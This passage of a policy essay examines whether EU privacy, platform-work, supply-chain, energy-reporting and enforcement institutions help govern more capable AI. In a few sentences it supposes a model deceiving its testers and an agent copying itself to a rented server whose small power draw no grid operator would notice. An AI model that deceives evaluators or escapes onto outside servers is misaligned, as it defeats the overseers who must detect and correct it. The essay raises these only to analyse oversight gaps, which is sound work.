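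Purpose limitation can also slow the concentration of data, since a company cannot freely combine the data from its email, maps and advertising businesses. This matters if control over data helps a few developers build the strongest systems. But strict rules can favour companies that already have billions of users to ask for consent. Article 88bis might favour the same companies by letting them use the data they already have. A competition authority would be better placed than a privacy regulator to deal with their advantage.

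Privacy authorities' powers may carry over to more capable AI better than their focus on personal data does. An order to delete a model works however capable the model is, provided nobody has copied the weights. Investigators who learn to test whether information about a person can still be extracted from a model could use similar tests for instructions on making a pathogen. In both cases, leaving the data out of training seems more reliable than trying to remove it later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text on biological threats before training, and the resulting models resisted later attempts to teach them the material. But the models could still use such information when it appeared in a prompt, so this safeguard would be weaker for an agent that can search the web.

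### When safety monitoring needs people's conversations

Developers look for dangerous use by examining what people ask their models to do. This can conflict with privacy law's rules on data minimisation and erasure. If someone plans an attack over 40 days by asking one innocent-looking question a day, a company that deletes conversations after 30 days can never see all the questions together. Some business customers also pay for services that store nothing, which leaves only checks made while the model is running.

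Keeping more data exposes many people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and an automatic detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 100,000 innocent conversations a day. If the company keeps flagged conversations for two years, it will eventually hold about 73 million innocent ones. Many of these will concern illness, crime or politics, and the collection would be very useful to a thief or an authoritarian government.

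The GDPR does not forbid AI developers to monitor how people use their systems. Its recitals recognise fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, and a company can refuse an erasure request when it needs the data for a legal claim. But the company has to show that it needs each kind of record and keeps none for longer than necessary. The AI Act makes this easier for high-risk systems, because it requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. The law sets no such minimum for most chatbot conversations, so each developer decides how long to keep them, weighing privacy against safety.

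Legislators could set that balance themselves. They could allow developers to keep flagged conversations for a fixed period, only for safety purposes, and require them to store these conversations separately from training data and log every employee who opens one. For all other conversations, a detector could keep a risk score for each account after the company deletes the text. A rising score might reveal the 40-day plan, but investigators would have to work out what the person was doing without the first ten questions.

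## Do labour and environmental limits help to govern stronger AI?

AI companies depend on workers who label training data and on large amounts of electricity, water and land. Labour and environmental laws limit how much harm the companies can cause other people in using them, but almost none of these laws depend on how capable an AI system is. Supporters still hope the laws will help govern stronger AI, because workers can see inside companies that regulators rarely enter, and a large training project needs a power supply that is hard to hide.

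### Software as the boss

Europe's most detailed law on AI at work, the European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024), was written with delivery riders and taxi drivers in mind. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, whose software assigns jobs, sets pay and suspends accounts. About 43 million people in the EU work through such apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). If a platform directs and controls the work, the directive presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of its rules on software also protect self-employed people.

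A platform may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while the person is not working. It may not infer someone's health, ethnicity or politics, or use personal data to predict whether workers will organise. The ban on predicting whether workers will organise followed a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

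By the first working day, the platform must tell workers which kinds of decision its software makes or supports, which factors matter most and how much weight each has. It must also give the grounds on which it closes accounts or refuses payment, and tell workers about changes in advance. Only a human may suspend or close an account, or make an equally harmful decision. Workers can get an explanation of any decision that software made or supported and ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Mistakes seem to be common. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared.

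Much of the directive would still work with more capable software. It applies to any electronic system that takes or supports significant decisions about workers, so it covers an agent that manages a thousand riders as fully as a simple rating formula. It also builds institutions' capacity to oversee these systems. Workers' representatives may bring in an expert of their choice to examine a new system, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Governments must give inspectors training and access to technical expertise. Employees who oversee the software are protected from dismissal for doing that job, including when they override it. Data protection authorities enforce the rules on algorithms and can impose fines as high as those under the GDPR. They already use their other powers in this area. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825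 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

However, the directive covers only digital labour platforms. A warehouse company does not become one by using an AI agent to manage its own staff, so those workers must rely on the GDPR, national labour law and, from December 2027, the AI Act.

Governments have also been slow to act. They had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries without a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*), although the directive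 forbids using it as a reason to lower protection.

The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can take them to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for missing the deadline on another directive, which protects whistleblowers.

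Subcontracting is a further problem because a platform can have another firm hire its riders, so the company whose software controls the work is not their employer. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has suggested making food delivery platforms employ their riders directly, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the idea. The directive requires equal protection for people hired through intermediaries but lets each country decide how to provide it.

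### The people who train the models

AI companies rely on people for much of the work behind their models, such as labelling images and video, rating a model's answers and sorting through violent or sexual material so that software can learn to recognise it. These people usually work for a contractor. The Platform Work Directive covers only platform work done in the EU, so it does not help someone who labels data in Nairobi for a European or American company.

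Most evidence about data work comes from workers, their unions and court papers. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes low wages, unpaid training and a lack of mental health protection among workers in the United States. Luciana's *This is Capitalism* describes monotony and impossible productivity targets at Apple's contractors in Spain. It is part of the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which workers study their own workplaces. These accounts show that the complaints are not confined to poor countries, but they do not show what the average data worker earns, because people with grievances are more likely to contribute to such projects.

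The most important lawsuits were filed in Kenya. Daniel Motaung, a former content moderator, sued Meta and its contractor Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union busting and inadequate mental health support. In March 2023 another 183 moderators sued after Meta moved the work to a new contractor, Majorel, alleging that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. According to court papers in the moderators' case, pay in Kenya was around $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 in other countries (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One man said he watched footage on his first day of militants making five bound men dig their own graves and then killing them. The companies deny the claims and say they provided professional support.

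Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the cases because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Nothias explains in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* how the judges rejected both arguments. One judge called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Meta's software. The Court of Appeal allowed the cases to continue in September 2024.

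That reasoning could matter well beyond content moderation. Much like the Platform Work Directive, it assigns responsibility to the company that controls the work through software, regardless of the contract terms. Courts will need a principle like this when several companies each run part of an AI agent and all deny being in charge.

But the cases also show how long a wealthy defendant can delay. Mediation failed in 2023, and the moderators' lawyer accused the companies of buying time. Meta then petitioned the Supreme Court, but the labour court refused to wait for the result, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Court allows Facebook moderators’ case against Meta to proceed*. In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). This order was procedural,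 and nearly four years after Motaung sued, the parties were still waiting for a hearing date.

Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has in effect taken Meta's side. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest over nuclear power.

### What remains of supply-chain due diligence

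European law could apply to data labelling in Nairobi through the company that buys the labelled data. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and act on what they find. It covers suppliers that help develop a service, so data labelling should count.

The EU postponed the directive in 2025 and cut it back in a revision that it adopted in February 2026.

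| | 2024 version | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million in EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Victims' claims for compensation | Common EU rules on liability | Left to national law |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |
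| Companies must comply | In stages from 2027 | From July 2029 |

Meta's European sales easily exceed the new limit, so it will have to examine firms like Sama. Companies may focus on the places where abuse is most likely, which is sensible, and content moderation in low-wage countries is an obvious candidate. A labeller would still gain little directly. She could complain to the company or a supervisory authority, but her ability to sue in Europe would depend on an individual country's law. A new AI developer with few employees and modest European sales could stay outside the directive even if it trained one of the most capable models.

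### Can workers act as a second line of oversight?

Data workers have already exposed one problem that outsiders had missed. In February 2026, workers at Sama told Swedish newspapers and a Kenyan journalist that they were labelling intimate footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, including recordings of people using the toilet and having sex. Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating on its own initiative, according to HapaKenya (2026). Exposing the problem took access to the footage and a willingness to talk, but no technical training.

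Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the newspapers published their story, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reports that Sama gave 1,108 workers six days' notice of redundancy. The timing does not prove that Meta was punishing the workers, but whatever its reason was, a labeller at another contractor who hears the story may well decide to keep quiet.

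Confidentiality agreements also discourage workers from speaking out. In August 2026, thirty former Sama workers sued and asked the court to void theirs. One said he was told to sign when he objected to the material, and the workers gave the court an exit form that would silence them for five years. Well-paid engineers have faced similar pressure. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

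Whistleblower law is meant to protect people in this position. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel. The directive protects contractors' and suppliers' staff as well as direct employees. They must normally approach the company or an authority before the press, and a worker employed by a Kenyan firm would have trouble enforcing the directive. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so they would probably not help a labeller at a contractor.

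These laws are among the most useful for stronger AI, because they do not require a regulator to know what to look for. If a model deceives its testers or tries to copy itself to another computer, the first people to know will probably be a few researchers at the company. A good reporting channel could get their report to an official within a day, while the next annual audit might be months away. The channel works only if the official can understand the report and act on it.

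Unions and works councils (elected bodies that represent a company's employees) offer a slower kind of oversight. In Germany, a works council can block software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance until the employer reaches an agreement with the council. Since 2021, the law has also presumed that a works council needs an outside expert when it examines AI. But in 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not monitor that use. A works council at the bank in the earlier example could ask useful questions about the loan agent before the bank deployed it, but would have no access to the laboratory that trained the model.

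Unions of data workers might have a closer view of what AI laboratories are doing. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union in Kenya, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes the country's Data Labelers Association, and *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports on Data Workers United, a new initiative to connect workers across countries. Organised workers could tell each other what they are asked to do and notice, for example, that several contractors had begun asking them for instructions on breaking into computer systems.

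Workers may provide only a limited check on stronger AI. Unions exist to improve pay and conditions, and a union that wins both may not object to a dangerous product. Fewer people may also see the work, because developers increasingly use AI to rate answers and generate training data. If no person carries out a process, there is no one to blow the whistle on it. This is a reason to keep some people in every important stage of training, even where the company no longer needs their labour, and to give them access to the records and protection if they speak out.

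### What companies must report about energy

Data centres' electricity use is metered, so measuring it does not depend on whistleblowers. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of global electricity, and expected the total to more than double by 2030. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September, could draw 946 megawatts. Running at full power all year, that equipment would use 8.3 terawatt-hours, more than all of Ireland's data centres used in 2024 (about 7 terawatt-hours, or 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity).

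The AI Act addresses energy mainly through documentation requirements and does not limit how much energy a model may use. The provider of a general-purpose model must record in its technical documentation the computing resources and time that training took, along with the model's energy consumption, which it may estimate from the computing resources if the figure is unknown. The AI Office can request this documentation, but the provider does not have to publish it. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

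A separate law, the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, requires the operator of any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report the site's electricity and water use, waste heat and share of renewable energy every year. The Commission publishes totals by country and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

Developers often disclose more when they apply for local permits. They usually have to tell a planning authority where they want to build and a grid company how much power they need. They may also need permission to draw water or run generators.

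| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act model file | The model, its training energy and its computing resources | The site |
| EU data-centre report | The site, its electricity and its water | Which models run there, and for what |
| Planning, grid and generator permits | The site, its planned megawatts and often its water or emissions | Usually the model, and sometimes the final customer |

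### What a power meter can reveal

A site that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses 216,000 megawatt-hours (100 × 24 × 90). From that figure, an official can estimate the largest model that anyone could have trained there in that time, but she can't tell whether anyone trained a model at all. The meter would show the same total if the site had spent those three months answering chatbot users' questions, or if twenty companies had each rented a share.

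The two records would be much more useful if officials compared them. If a developer's file under the AI Act listed 200,000 megawatt-hours of training and the site's report showed 216,000 for the same months, an official could be fairly sure that one project had used most of the site's electricity. If the developer listed only 50,000, the official would have reason to ask what the rest was for. But the records go to different authorities, and no one is required to match them. The data-centre reports also arrive late. A training run that ended in March 2026 would appear in a report due in May 2027, when the model had probably been on sale for a year. Neither record would cover a training run in Texas by a company that used the model only internally.

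A live power meter could distinguish training from other work better than an annual total. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia explain why in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power demand swings sharply. Serving customers produces a smoother pattern. But the swings can damage the grid, and the engineers' aim was to smooth them out. Grid operators also want companies to remove them, so a regulator who relied on this signal might lose it.

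The first Colossus site, in Memphis, shows how visibility works in practice. Elon Musk's company xAI built the site's first phase in 122 days in 2024 and brought in gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power. An environmental group photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines, which had a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts and no air permits. Thermal images showed that most of them were running. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

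Air-pollution law therefore helped outsiders measure one of the world's largest AI projects, and a model developer would have found it hard to hide this information. Governments that do not know where the large projects are also gain an address at which to start asking questions. But by then the project was already training models, residents had breathed the exhaust for about a year, and the permit contained no information about what the computers were for.

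### Permits and moratoria in 2026

Some governments have tried to stop or slow data centre construction directly. Ireland's energy regulator ended a long restriction on new data centres around Dublin in December 2025, but new sites must provide enough generation or storage to match their demand and get most of their annual electricity from new renewable sources. In the United States, many towns and counties have adopted moratoria, and by February 2026 legislators in at least six states had introduced bills for statewide ones. Maine's legislature passed a pause on large data centres that April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in Jay.

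Most of these disputes concern electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez connected them to AI itself with a bill to halt data centre construction nationwide until Congress had passed safeguards for AI. This is an unusual and clever use of land-use politics, because a growing number of voters have a proposed data centre in their town, while few have a frontier laboratory.

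Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, reported that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American data centre projects between late March and June 2025. That total includes delayed projects, which may still open.

Other projects move when a government refuses them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer went ahead on land outside the city limits, with a new design that used far less water for cooling. This was a valuable gain for residents who had worried about the desert's water, but the amount of computing hardly changed. Projects also move between countries. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and by the time it resumed in 2022, developers had begun building across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which became one of Asia's fastest-growing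 data centre markets.

Frontier developers have more choice than most companies about where to build data centres. They can split their computing among several sites, generate their own power and negotiate with governments that want them. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The same year, the American president ordered officials to speed up permits for large data centres, and the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's capacity. A moratorium in one county can delay a data centre, but many places with spare power would have to refuse new ones at about the same time to slow the development of stronger AI. Each would give up jobs and tax revenue that a neighbour could collect.

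Relocation can leave governments knowing less than before. If strict European rules drove a project to a country that published no permits and had no AI regulator, Europe would save the water the project would have used, but would no longer know where the project was.

### Why a greener model is no safer

Even perfect environmental limits would do little to keep a capable AI system under control. Suppose two developers train identical models, but one has better chips and uses half the electricity. Energy rules rightly favour the more efficient developer, but its model could deceive testers just as well as the other's, and the savings might pay for a larger model next year.

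Energy limits also become much less effective once training ends. If one copy of a model runs on a server that draws 10 kilowatts, a site the size of Colossus 2 could power almost 95,000 such servers. An agent that copied itself to a single rented server elsewhere would draw about a thousandth of one per cent as much power as that site, too little for any grid operator to notice. The International Energy Agency's totals and Ireland's connection rules would not help to find it either.

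Labour law has the same limitation. A company can pay its labellers well, consult its works council and let every dismissed courier speak to a human being, and still lose control of an AI agent. This is a reason not to present labour and environmental protections as a safety policy for stronger AI. The laws are still justified, because a moderator who needs psychiatric care, or a family living beside unlicensed turbines, deserves protection whether or not it helps with a future AI system.

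A small change would make the environmental rules more useful for that purpose. Before connecting a site of 100 megawatts or more to the grid, a government could require the operator to name the main companies that will use the computers and say whether they plan to train models there. The operator would update this information when a large customer changed, and the energy authority would pass it to the body that supervises AI developers. A government has the most leverage before the power is on, when the operator usually deals with officials from a grid company or a county planning office.

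## Are the enforcing institutions getting stronger?

Information about where companies train their models is useful only if an official has the time, skill and legal power to act on it. In the EU, that official would probably work in the AI Office, which gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. If AI rules strengthen the institutions that enforce them, the effect should be visible there.

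### What the AI Office can do

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a set of powers that officials can use one after another as a case gets more serious:

- They can demand documents and information, such as a model's technical file and a summary of its training data.
- If the documents leave doubts, or the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint outside experts. The provider must give them access, including to source code if they ask for it.
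- They can require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the worst cases they can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.
- The Commission can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion.

None of these powers depends on what the model is for, so they would also apply to a much more capable model. Officials can also order a withdrawal without first working out why a model misbehaves. A recall would be less effective if the developer had already published the weights, as DeepSeek had before Italy banned its service.

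Most cases will probably end well before a recall. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", and models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding, much as it does in competition cases. This could resolve cases quickly, but officials who cannot test a model themselves will struggle to tell whether a commitment would reduce the risk or is just easy for the provider to meet.

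The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months and others soon after. Christoph thinks this persuaded platforms to take the law seriously, although the first fine, €120 million for X, didn't come until December 2025. The AI Office started at a similar pace. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. But the platform team had more people, many of whom had spent years enforcing competition law.

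### How many people it has

In December 2024, the German MEP Axel Voss (2024) called the AI Office "massively understaffed" in *Getting serious about AI rules*. The office has grown since. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave a higher staff figure in autumn 2025, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported an even higher one from the commissioner responsible. Soares (2026) gives the most detailed count in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

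| Date | Whole office | Staff closest to enforcement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 implementing the Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in AI safety | Agence Europe |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 in AI safety, 34 in regulation and compliance | Soares |

The office grew by about 70 per cent in 19 months, which is respectable for a public body but slower than it had planned. In autumn 2025 it wanted to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. In July 2026 it was still 15 short of that.

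The safety team matters most for more capable AI, and it seems to have stopped growing. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put the team, which evaluates models, at 36 people in July. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) cites a *New York Times* count of about 40 in late September. The counts may differ only because they included different staff. The Commission's guidance names four systemic risks: biological attacks, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. If a team of 38, midway between the two counts, were divided evenly, each risk would have nine or ten people, including managers, to cover every leading developer.

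Pour Demain, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI rules, estimated that the office will need at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The compliance and safety teams together have 72, and not all of them work on models. Voss wanted at least 200 in those two teams. Both figures come from people who want a bigger office, and there is no good way to check them because nobody has supervised this industry before. But the office would need to hire even to reach half of Pour Demain's figure.

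The Commission has proposed funding 38 more posts from the EU's 2027 budget. In late November, Parliament gave final approval to that budget, which is €300 million larger than the Commission had requested. The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026) lists research, energy, transport and civil protection among the areas that gained funding. Even if all 38 posts went to the two enforcement teams, those teams would have 110 people.

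An earlier plan was larger. In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the office wanted 53 extra people for duties it expected to gain from the Digital Omnibus on AI. These duties include supervising AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms. Some of the new staff will therefore handle new work.

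Low pay is one of several obstacles to hiring at the office. Transformer found it advertising salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Applicants must also be EU citizens, the office faces political pressure to balance nationalities, and hiring takes so long that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. The office has since filled it.

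About half of the AI Office does work other than enforcement. The European Commission also gives it the job of promoting "an innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI". The US Atomic Energy Commission had similar duties, to both regulate and promote nuclear power, and this led it to cut safety research. There is no evidence that the AI Office has done anything like this, but the European Commission, which wants Europe to catch up in AI, decides how large each of the office's teams should be.

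A team this small can work only while there are few companies to watch. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI developers' risk management, advises the office to concentrate on the handful with the most capable models. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this group might grow. Few companies can afford the amount of computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If developers found cheaper ways to reach the same ability, more of them would need watching and the threshold would no longer identify them.

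### The missing standards

The AI Office looks better prepared than the bodies responsible for applying the high-risk rules. Those rules depend on technical standards, most of which do not exist.

Under the Act, for example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider of a credit-scoring program has to decide whether to count refused applicants who would have repaid as errors, and how to identify them when they never got a loan. It also has to decide whether an error rate of 8 per cent is acceptable if the loan officers' rate was 12 per cent. A harmonised standard would give the provider a method for making these decisions, and an inspector could check that the provider had followed it.

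In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. The final text of the Act appeared in July 2024 and the standards were due the following April, which left committees that work by consensus about nine months to turn the text into detailed procedures. The bodies missed that deadline and the next, and in October 2026 all but the quality-management standard were still in development, according to the European Parliament.

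### National authorities that started late

Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules. By early 2026, only nine of the 27 had officially done so and ten more were in the process, according to *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026). Each government must also tell the Commission every two years how much money and how many people its authorities have. The first report was also due in August 2025, according to DLA Piper (2025), so many governments had to report on authorities they had not yet officially named.

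France planned to divide the work among 14 existing bodies. This has some merit, because a banking supervisor already understands loans and would only have to learn about the loan agent. But all 14 would need people who understand AI.

Poland chose to build one new commission, KRiBSI, because its government expected that having 14 bodies compete for scarce specialists would drive up the cost of hiring them. The finance ministry then objected to the cost of an independent office to support the commission. The draft law of February 2026 would place the commission's staff and budget inside the digital ministry, whose policies the commission is supposed to oversee independently. An unpaid expert advisory council would help fill gaps in knowledge.

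The Polish draft has a provision worth copying, which would let a company ask the commission for a binding opinion on how the Act applies to its product. A lender could find out whether its agent counts as a high-risk system, and officials would have to study the agent to answer. They could then start learning before the high-risk rules apply, which most of their European colleagues will find difficult.

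### How the delay happened, and whether it was wise

By late 2025, companies faced an August 2026 deadline with no standards to follow and, in most countries, no authority to consult. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until the standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2027 for Annex III uses. Legislators instead made December 2027 the fixed start date for those uses. The rules will therefore take effect then even if the standards are late again, unless the EU amends the Act a second time.

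Supporters of the delay have a good practical argument. Without it, a small provider would have had to guess what the law required and pay consultants to help. If it guessed wrong, an inexperienced authority might have fined it for failing to meet a standard that nobody had set, and a court might then have overturned the fine. Italy's privacy authority lost its whole case against OpenAI over a question of jurisdiction. A few early defeats like that could discredit a new regulator for years.

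Opponents fear that the delay will make the law ineffective, because the governments and standards bodies that missed their deadlines faced no consequences and companies learned that the Act's deadlines can be postponed. Companies also get 16 more months to sell systems that can stay exempt after the delay ends. Officials lose 16 months of practice enforcing the law, which could help them find its gaps, as the American drug regulator did by trying to enforce its 1906 law.

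A third group thinks the EU has delayed unworkable duties without fixing them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

A short delay was probably right when the standards were missing, because an authority gets little useful practice from enforcing a rule that neither it nor the company can interpret. The delay will be justified only if the institutions use the time. They have published one standard so far and have a year left.

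### What eight years of privacy enforcement produced

The GDPR is better evidence of how ordinary rules can strengthen a regulator, because authorities have enforced it since May 2018. Ireland's authority had about 30 employees in 2014 and more than 200 a decade later. It has fined Meta €1.2 billion and TikTok €530 million. It also made Meta pause its AI training and took X to court over Grok. Europe therefore owed much of the capacity it used in its early disputes with AI developers to a privacy law that predates the first large language models.

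The rest of the GDPR enforcement record is weaker. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reported in 2024 that most data protection authorities lacked the staff and money for their work. The privacy group noyb calculated that about 1.3 per cent of the authorities' cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, though this understates what the authorities achieved, because many complaints are minor or settled early. Cross-border cases can take years because authorities in different countries disagree about how to handle them. The EU has agreed deadlines for these cases, which will apply from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

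The AI Act avoids some of this problem for general-purpose models by giving enforcement to the Commission alone, which Christoph contrasts with the fragmented GDPR system. For high-risk systems, the Act leaves enforcement to national authorities. If the same AI loan agent refuses applicants in Warsaw and Paris, one applicant may have a far better equipped regulator than the other, as happens with privacy complaints.

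The GDPR also gives reason for patience, because Ireland's data protection authority grew mostly after it had a demanding law to enforce and large companies to supervise. National AI authorities might grow in the same way after 2027, but it is too early to tell because the rules that would justify hiring more people have not taken effect.

### Colorado and Washington

Opponents of the European delay could point to Colorado, where legislators delayed the state's 2024 act, the first broad American law on high-risk AI. In May 2026, before the act had applied, they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law keeps notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and a chance for human review, but drops the general duty of care and the required impact assessments. The state's attorney general will learn less as a result, because the assessments would have forced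 companies to look for problems and record what they found.

Colorado was also under pressure from the federal government. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's act by name, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order cannot itself cancel a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

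It can still make a state hesitate to invest in enforcement. An attorney general who expects to lose a law next year will find it hard to justify hiring three engineers to enforce it. If Congress replaced the state laws with a strong federal one, a single well-funded agency could be much better than fifty small ones, particularly for frontier models. A ban on state laws with no federal replacement would remove both the rules and the reason to hire anyone to enforce them. That outcome has become less likely because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Voter surveys suggest that worries about AI and data centres contributed to the result, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

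### Testers without powers

Britain has a large group of experts but no AI law for them to enforce, the opposite of Poland. The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 to study the most capable models, employed around 250 people by August 2025, about 90 of them in technical roles. It began with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million that Transformer reports for the AI Office. It could pay more than ordinary civil service salaries and hire people of almost any nationality. Its recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

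The British institute can test models only if developers agree. This arrangement has worked better than one might expect. The institute tested Anthropic's Mythos and published its findings on the model's hacking ability. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators, by contrast, had trouble in 2026 getting access to some frontier models, including Mythos. Companies have reasons to cooperate with the institute, because its skilled testers may find a dangerous fault before customers do and cannot fine the company afterwards. But a company can also refuse, and the institute cannot keep a model off the market if the results are bad.

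The American institute had even less protection. President Biden's government founded it in 2023, the day after his executive order on AI, and at first it mostly tested models in partnership with the companies that made them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with different priorities and without the money Watney thought it needed. A new president would have found the institute harder to change if a law had created it and listed its duties.

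Since August the AI Office has had the power that both institutes lack, but it still needs more of their skill. In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and two other groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computation a company used and whether its test results are accurate. An official can demand a developer's safety report by letter, but checking whether the report is true may require running the model for weeks on expensive computers.

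### Which rules built the capacity?

The institutions gained most of their new technical skill because of concern about the most capable models. The AI Office exists because of the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators added to rules on everyday uses. Its safety team recruited from the same small community as the British institute, and sometimes from the institute itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in 2019 for bringing together work on near-term and long-term AI risks, now chairs the Act's scientific panel.

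Britain is the clearest case. It built the largest government team of this kind without passing a general law on hiring software or credit scores, so rules on everyday uses of AI were evidently not necessary. Such rules have also not been enough elsewhere. New York's hiring law produced auditors who compare selection rates, and most EU countries had not named an authority six months after the deadline.

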